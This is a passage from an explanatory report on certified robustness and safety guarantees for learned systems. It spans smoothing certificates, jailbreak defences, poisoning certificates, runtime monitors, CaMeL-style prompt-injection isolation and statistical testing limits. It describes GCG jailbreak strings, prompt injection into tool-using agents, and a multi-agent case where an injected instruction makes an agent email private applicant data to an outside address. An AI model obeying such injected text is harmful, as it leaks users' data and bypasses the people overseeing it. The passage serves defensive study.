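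The defender cannot check every possible noisy copy, so it estimates pA from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound was too high. If the bound was not above one half, the system abstained. This chance of error comes from the defender's random draws, so an attacker who cannot predict the noise cannot exploit it.

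The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the defender cannot claim a true share above 0.99993, because a share of 0.99993 would still produce complete agreement once in a thousand tries. With σ = 0.5, R is then at most about 1.9. A million copies would raise this limit only to about 2.2.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Small onboard computers are much slower. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method took 691 seconds to certify one small CIFAR-10 photograph on a Raspberry Pi 4, even with a compact network.

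Classifying an image without calculating its radius is much faster. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photograph, and the system abstained on 12% of them. However, an attacker can make a change slightly smaller than R that brings the vote close to even, so the system keeps abstaining. A car that relied on such a classifier would need a safe way to respond when it gets no answer.

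Noise also hides detail, and in the ImageNet experiments accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. The network has to be trained on noisy images. Lin and colleagues report that standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified 45.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5 with such training, but only 0.2% without it.

### Limits on every pixel

Smoothing with this kind of noise gives much weaker guarantees when an attacker can change every pixel a little. If an image has d colour values and each changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d, so a certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers such changes only up to ε = R/√d. For R = 1, this limit is about nine brightness steps for a handwritten digit (784 values), 4.6 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072) and 0.7 for an ImageNet photograph (150,528).

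An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 12.2 to cover the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on ImageNet. Since 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white, and few networks could recognise anything through so much noise.

Other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also describes negative results. Blum, Dick, Manoj and Zhang proved in 2020 that any noise that can certify a fixed per-pixel limit for every network must grow roughly in proportion to √d.

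Higher resolution shrinks the per-pixel limit when the extra pixels contain detail that the network needs and that larger noise would hide. If each pixel instead becomes four identical ones, as in the enlarged digits discussed earlier, the network can average each block and tolerate twice the noise. R then doubles along with √d, so the per-pixel limit stays the same.

### The best results on ImageNet

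Recent methods put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of the classifier. The theorem still applies because the diffusion model and classifier together count as one network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its classifiers this way and describes the approach as state of the art.

The denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and produces an image quite unlike the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for the noise that caused the largest classification errors after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting denoised images. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii.

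| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Lin and colleagues (2026) | 58.2% | 46.5% | Not given | Not given |

The 2025 results are the best of the three, but they come from only 100 photographs, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used 10,000 noisy copies per photograph instead of 100,000. Even at σ = 1, this limits the radius to 3.2, so a photograph counts at radius 3 only if almost every copy gets the same label, and using more copies might raise the 29%.

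On small photographs, smoothing is competitive with exact proof. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, so a certificate at radius 0.5 covers that change. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of their test images at radius 0.5, while a verifier in the 2026 competition proved 66% at 2/255 for the standard network.

The 2026 method is faster, at 10.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph instead of 123.5, but its certificates are doubtful. It runs the network once, uses a linear approximation of the network near that image to calculate how the output would respond to noise, and draws the votes from this approximation. The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of votes, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network.

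That difference may be large. On CIFAR-10, when the network was trained without noise, standard smoothing classified only 8.4% of images correctly, even at radius zero, while Lin and colleagues report 85.4% for their method. Standard smoothing samples the real network's votes, so if both figures are for the same network, the approximation is badly wrong. The method's results are better read as estimates than as certificates.

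### Voting on altered prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. One automated attack, GCG, searches for a string of odd-looking characters to add after the request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in these strings could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. A separate judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

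SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails if at least k of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. In attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, prompts averaged 168 characters, including an added string that averaged 95. Changing 10% of a prompt of that length alters 16 characters. If k is 8, a copy altered this way has a 78% chance of getting at least eight changes in the added string. With ten such copies, the attack fails on at least half of them about 99% of the time.

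Cohen and colleagues measure the votes on one image and deduce what happens for every image nearby. Robey and colleagues instead start from an attack and assume how it fails, which they call a simplifying assumption. Their certificate therefore covers only k-unstable attacks, not any stated set of prompts, and the defender cannot tell in advance which attacks are k-unstable.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, they fitted a curve that gives 4.4% success after six random changes and never falls below 1.3%. Their version therefore assumes that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In the example above, ε = 0.1 lowers each copy's chance of stopping the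 attack from 78% to 70%, and the ten-copy guarantee from 99% to about 95%.

The new assumption is more realistic, but the certificate requires an ε for one particular attack, whereas the fitted curve averages over many. If nine out of ten added strings always fail after k changes and one always survives, the average is 0.1, but the surviving string wins the vote however many copies the defender makes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who optimised a string to survive random changes could make the measured ε useless.

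### Hiding words

A certificate closer to the one for images comes from hiding parts of the prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly hid some of the user's tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads). The model classified many such copies of the prompt as safe or harmful, and the majority decided. They also trained the model to cope with missing words. On Llama-3, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This drop was measured against particular attacks. The certificate is a separate claim that no change to a limited number of tokens can reverse the vote.

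The reported certificates do not follow from the proof. If an attacker changes some tokens, the copies that hide all the changed tokens stay the same. These copies make up a share ρ of the total. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other copies, so the winning label can lose a share 1 − ρ of the vote and its rival can gain as much. The vote is safe only if the original lead was more than 2(1 − ρ). Since a lead cannot exceed 100%, ρ must be more than one half.

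In the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single changed token appears in 70% of copies and ρ is 0.3. The method therefore cannot certify even one changed token, yet Cheng and colleagues report an average of 14.6 against GCG. The theorem as printed requires a smaller lead than the proof does, but even that version would allow at most seven changed tokens. Keeping only 10% of the tokens could certify up to six by the correct formula, but the model then scored 34.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.3% when 90% of tokens were kept.

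### Conversations

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only a 0.60 probability that a ten-turn conversation is safe throughout. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) improve on this bound in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* by grouping similar conversation states. They separately estimate how safe it is to stay within a group, how safe it is to move between groups, and how well the conversation keeps its distance from unsafe states.

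For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the bound was 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten. Even if the bound is correct, an attacker could succeed up to 45% of the time within five turns. In these tests, each of the attacker's messages could differ from a reference message by at most five characters.

The bound is also less certain than a proof, because the method estimates safety probabilities from 100 samples per group and builds the groups from 500 safe conversations. These samples cannot establish the worst case over all conversations, since an attacker may steer the conversation towards a state that nobody sampled. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may not cover such states.

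### Why paraphrases fall outside

The request "Tell me how to pick a lock" can be paraphrased as "Explain opening a door without its key". Both have seven words, but the words differ in every position, which is more than the six tokens that hiding words could certify even at its most extreme setting. The paraphrase is also 12 characters longer, so it lies outside the five-character limit for conversations. SmoothLLM and its probabilistic version don't set a distance limit, but they depend on the attack failing after a few typing errors. A model would probably still understand the paraphrase with several letters wrong.

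All four certificates therefore do not cover ordinary paraphrasing. To prove anything about a changed input, the defender must calculate how much the noisy versions of the original and changed inputs overlap. For images, the overlap depends only on the distance between the two inputs, and for text with hidden words, it depends only on how many tokens changed. Robey and colleagues suggest using random paraphrases instead of random characters. Certifying this method would require a bound on how often two differently worded requests lead to the same paraphrase, and nobody has found one that holds for ordinary language.

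### Tampered training data

Smoothing protects a finished model, but an attacker may instead poison the training data by adding or altering examples. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes certificates against poisoning as less developed than those against changes to inputs, mainly because it is hard to calculate how a changed example affects all of training.

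Voting can limit the effect of poisoned training data without adding random noise. In a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the majority vote. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on an image, with 70 choosing "stop sign", 20 choosing "speed limit" and 10 choosing other labels. At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 poisoned examples, "stop sign" still wins by at least 46 to 44, but a 25th could produce a tie. This guarantee is absolute and holds however strange the poisoned examples are. It requires that adding an example never moves other examples into different parts of the training data, and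 that training on the same data always produces the same model.

However, each model learns from only 1% of the data, or 500 of 50,000 training images, which usually makes it much less accurate. The 24 poisoned images are also only 0.05% of the collection. Later versions of the method get larger guarantees from the same data, but they still require many models, and training even one large language model is extremely expensive.

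Other methods track the effect of poisoning through training. *FullCert* (2024) propagates deterministic bounds through both training and use, much as a verifier propagates them through the layers of a trained network. The bounds tend to widen at every training step.

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, use a tool from control engineering called a barrier certificate. They treat training as a system whose state is the network's parameters, which change with each training step. In its simplest form, a barrier is a function of that state that is zero or less at the start, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases during a step. Finding such a function proves that training can't reach an unsafe state.

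The method uses a second neural network as the barrier and trains it on a finite set of poisoned training runs. A statistical bound then extends the result to runs outside that set, with a stated confidence. The method certified robustness to meaningful amounts of poisoning on three small-image datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Unlike the voting method's guarantee, this one covers changes to the data up to a certain size and does not require knowing how many examples the attacker altered.

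The statistical step is the weak point because bounds of this kind normally apply to new runs drawn in the same way as the sampled ones, but an attacker chooses the poison deliberately and may pick a run that the sampling would almost never produce. The voting certificate does not have this weakness. Neither method protects against backdoors that an untrusted trainer writes directly into the parameters.

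## Guarantees from the system around the model

Exact proofs and smoothing certificates both concern the learned model's outputs. Engineers can instead use an older method and prove only that the equipment around the model will keep its mistakes from causing harm. This works however large or opaque the model is, and engineers can retrain it without losing the proof.

### A monitor and a fallback

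*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes Simplex, the best-known design of this kind. Simplex pairs an untrusted controller that does the job well most of the time with a fallback controller that performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks whether the machine is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and a switching rule hands over control before the machine can leave those states. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and an industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes how to use it for aircraft functions too complex to certify in the usual way.

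The untrusted controller can be a person. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts the aircraft's path. If the pilot is about to fly into the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a parked lorry. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², so stopping from speed v takes v²/12 metres, or 33.3 metres at the current speed. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². At worst, the network accelerates at this rate until the next check. The car then covers 2.0 metres, reaches 20.3 m/s and needs another 34.3 metres to stop. The switching rule therefore leaves the network in control only if the lorry is at least 36.4 metres away, and it recalculates this threshold for each new speed.

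If a check passes, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the network does in between. If a check fails, the fallback brakes at once, and the car has room to stop because the previous check passed. A car that starts with enough room therefore never hits the lorry. The argument does not depend on the network's parameters, so it holds for any network, including one with a backdoor, as long as the network cannot bypass the monitor.

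The argument depends on the sensors, the brakes and the road. If the sensor overstates the distance to the lorry by 10 metres, the fallback starts braking at a true distance of 26.4 metres or less, and the car hits the lorry at 9 m/s (33 km/h) or more. If the sensor is correct but a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 36.4 metres hits the lorry at about 10 m/s.

An engineer who knows that the distance error never exceeds 10 metres can add 10 metres to the threshold, and the proof holds again. But that figure has to come from tests of the sensor, and no margin helps if the car does not detect the lorry at all. A larger margin also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often. The problem is worse when one network turns images directly into steering commands, because there may be no separate distance estimate to check. *Science of Safe AI* calls for new ways to certify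 such systems, and gives the example of an aircraft autopilot guided by visual input.

The fallback also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Even stopping can cause trouble when many cars do it at once, as Waymo's waiting robotaxis did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Shields and safe distances

A system can correct individual commands instead of handing over control completely. A control barrier function is a number that stays at zero or above as long as the machine is safe, such as the distance to a lorry ahead minus the distance needed to stop. A filter changes each command by the smallest amount that keeps this number from falling below zero. In *Position*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that such guarantees weaken when assumptions about the environment fail during operation.

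Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries some dangerous actions as it learns. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, blocked unsafe actions both during and after training. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. A program then works backwards from the forbidden states. It marks each state in which every available action could lead to a forbidden or already marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a forbidden or marked state.

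For example, suppose a 100-litre tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The level rises by up to 2 litres a second with the valve open and falls by up to 1 litre a second with it closed. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it above 94 litres and closing it at 3 litres or below. Within those limits, the learner can try anything. But if the level can really rise by 3 litres a second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 94 litres, which could overfill the tank by 3 litres.

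Mobileye, which makes driving systems, used the same kind of reasoning for traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The minimum distance behind another car is

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at rate b or harder, while the front car brakes at rate B or less. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 23.9 metres.

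Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where a pedestrian could be hidden from view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all vehicles follow the rules, none will collide. A single car that follows them can still be hit, but it should not cause the crash.

The main criticism is that the proof assumes correct positions and speeds, while many of the hard problems in automated driving are in perception. The proof's other inputs are uncertain too. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, showed that slopes, curves and patches of ice change how hard each car can brake, so the car would need detailed information about the road. The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the assumptions such a safety model must make but leaves others to choose the values.

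Mobileye uses two redundant perception systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. This figure depends heavily on independence. If one in a hundred of the camera system's misses has a cause that also makes the radar and lidar system miss, both will miss about one obstacle in a million.

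### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A language-model agent can use tools to, for example, send email or move money. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues observe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that such defences rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

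In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed this into a system called CaMeL at Google DeepMind, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short computer program.
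2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answer becomes a value in the program, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

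*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, but cannot add a fourth step, such as a payment. A policy can also block the message, because the address is tagged as coming from untrusted text.

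Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting property control-flow integrity. The agent takes only actions that are in the plan, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but it cannot create new ones. This guarantee holds for every possible injected text, including the paraphrases that no smoothing certificate covers, because it does not depend on how either model reacts to the text.

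Control-flow integrity does not make the agent's answers correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked proofs about two-model designs, states that an injection can make an answer wrong and that the plan then uses that answer. For instance, if a user asks for a summary of reviews, an attacker can still plant a false one.

Checking the tags can also miss a leak. Suppose the plan sends one fixed message if the quarantined model answers 1 and a different fixed message otherwise. An injection can make the model answer 1 exactly when a private note contains a 1. Neither message contains private data, so both pass the check, but anyone who sees which message was sent learns whether the note contains a 1. To prevent this, the tags must also record which private values influenced the choice of message.

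### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

The loss depends on how well the privileged model writes programs. *CapLite* (2026) describes a simple chat task, with no attack, in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters made 30 model calls under CaMeL without using any tools, and another small model returned no program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their own version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

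Better models will not remove every limitation, because some requests lie outside the operating envelope of a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, nobody can write the plan without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes this point about tasks whose next step depends on untrusted content, and notes that showing this content to the privileged model would break the isolation.

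### When secure agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In their system of three CaMeL agents, a coordinator requested details of job applicants from a database agent and had a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. A malicious instruction in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

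Each agent followed its own plan exactly, but the system failed where one agent's untrusted data became another agent's trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, so that a receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so an attacker who targets this weakness may succeed much more often.

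CaMeL's policies check tool calls one at a time, as they happen. CaMeLoT, a tool by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the plan could take and searches those paths for violations of ordering rules. For example, a rule might let an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after a security team approves. If CaMeLoT finds a violation, it sends the path that breaks the rule to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. To keep the diagram finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

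### Contracts between layers

An agent that controls a robot needs guarantees about its movements as well as its instructions. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks, connected by assume-guarantee contracts. Each layer guarantees some property with a stated probability if its assumptions hold, and that guarantee supplies the assumptions of the next layer.

Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings, and rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The second checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain. It blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The third monitors and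 corrects the robot's movements as they happen.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can run all three checks, because each check needs information that becomes available at a different time. One component could run the checks in turn, but they say this would recreate the three layers inside it. So their argument supports checking at three stages, whether or not each stage has its own component.

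The probability that all three guarantees hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. If the layers fail on 1%, 2% and 0.5% of tasks, the system fails on at most the sum, 3.5%, and is safe on at least 96.5%. A robot that carries out 20 tasks a day could therefore fail about five times a week.

Bensalem and colleagues list estimating the three percentages as an open problem, because an agent's successive actions are not independent samples and conditions drift after deployment. They also list extending the contracts to several agents. The notification agent's failure shows how easily an assumption can break in that setting. The second layer relies on an estimate of the robot's surroundings, so it has the same weakness as the monitor in the braking example.

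### World models and gatekeepers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this kind of guarantee to much more capable AI systems and to broader harms. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

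A gatekeeper can then block any output without a certificate. For instance, an AI might propose which power stations should run tomorrow. The world model would describe demand, the power lines and possible faults, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in 100,000. The operator would use only plans the verifier had certified.

The usual objection is that no world model is accurate enough for open settings. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require far more detailed models and measurements than anyone can expect to have. A model of the power grid can leave out a cyberattack, and a model of medical advice would have to predict what patients will do with it.

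Proponents reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is cautious. The braking proof needs only a guarantee that the car can brake at 6 m/s² or harder, not an exact model of tyres and asphalt. Similarly, a world model can give a range of possibilities where nobody knows the probabilities. During use, a monitor can compare events with the model and switch to a fallback when they don't match.

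This reply works for physical systems with a few well-understood quantities. In open settings, the ranges would have to be so wide that almost no useful action could be certified, or they would omit something important. A monitor may detect the omission too late, and a fallback only helps if a safe state still exists. So the objection seems right for a general-purpose assistant, but much weaker for a power grid.

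### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple originally led the programme, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. It set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

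ARIA (2025) stopped the part of the programme that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning team, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities soon. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who wrote the plan and now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

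The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, funded with £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in everyday use. Physical systems remain a later goal. Ammann says such a system could combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified together, which is essentially Simplex. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

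### What AI has made cheap to prove

Proving properties of ordinary software used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would change this, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof, no matter how unreliable the AI that wrote it is.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) supports that forecast. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

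The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Anthropic turned these tests into specifications for 239 small programs. Each specification requires the program to finish without a crash or a memory error on every input under 64 megabytes. A file of that size contains about 512 million bits, so the proofs cover roughly 2 to the power of 512 million possible inputs, far more than any fuzz test could try.

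The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests missed.

These guarantees have an operating envelope too. They cover single-threaded RISC-V programs, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. They do not cover errors involving several threads, faulty hardware or parts of a library that the 239 programs never use. RISC-V is also much less common than x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program, but x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

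"Does not crash" was also an unusually convenient specification, because it suits nearly every program and the existing tests already expressed it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to choosing the right specification and model as proofs have become easier to produce. For example, Anthropic's project also produced a proven interpreter for part of the Python language. The proof shows that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python, so testing was still needed to check whether it behaves like the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the two gave the same results on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs.

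Software proofs that are easy to produce can strengthen the code around a learned model, such as CaMeL's interpreter or the code that decides when a car must brake. They have not produced similar guarantees about what learned models do in the world. An AI can write a proof that the braking code correctly compares the reported distance with 36.4 metres, but the accuracy of that distance depends on the weather, the sensor and the object ahead, so engineers have to estimate the error from measurements.

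## Statistical bounds from tests, and what change does to them

Suppose engineers check the car's distance sensor against an accurate reference at 1,000 randomly chosen moments of driving, and its error never exceeds 10 metres. These tests put an upper bound on how often larger errors happen. But the braking proof assumes that larger errors never happen, and no number of tests can establish that.

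### The rule of three

If the sensor fails at a rate p, it passes one random test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability is 5% when pn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. A sensor with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore fail at least once in n tests with more than 95% probability. Engineers who see no failures in n tests can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

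For the sensor, the limit is 0.3%. For the AI that prescribes acne treatments, the limit on the rate of serious errors would still be almost 3% after 100 patients without one. Failures raise the limit to about 4.7/n after one failure in n trials and 6.3/n after two.

The 95% means that the method gives a wrong limit at most once in 20 uses. It is not the probability that this particular sensor is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers knew about it beforehand.

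The tests must be independent and must resemble the cases that arise in use, in the same proportions. A thousand readings from one dry afternoon count as far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Running a test for every set of conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) doesn't meet this requirement either. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that coverage measures which conditions the tests reached and does not translate directly into an estimate of the remaining risk.

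### Targets that testing cannot reach

Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

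In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program's reliability watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program would therefore have to run for a billion hours without failure before the observer could give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

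Aviation authorities responded by judging the development process instead of setting a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice is far from sufficient evidence for 10⁻⁹. They prefer systems that do not depend on such a figure. For example, British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands can support a claim of one failure in 10,000. Separate equipment has to provide the rest of the protection, much as the fallback does in Simplex.

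Road deaths are more frequent than airliner failures, but still too rare for a test fleet to measure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

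That distance would support only the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates take much less driving to test. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million injury-free miles are enough to support the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and robotaxi fleets have long since driven farther than that.

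### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three doesn't account for what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But when failures are rare, small details of the prior can determine the result, and nobody can justify all of them.

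In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two defensible statements, then takes the least favourable result across all priors consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. In its example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are.

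The worst case puts the other 10% of the probability just above the human death rate p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the evidence must multiply them by 2.11. A run of n miles without a death multiplies them by e^(0.99pn), which reaches 2.11 at 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the evidence must multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles without a death, more than the rule of three requires.

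After a single death, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the classical limit of 4.7/n requires about 435 million. The assessor's statement allows a good car to be almost perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence against the car being good.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

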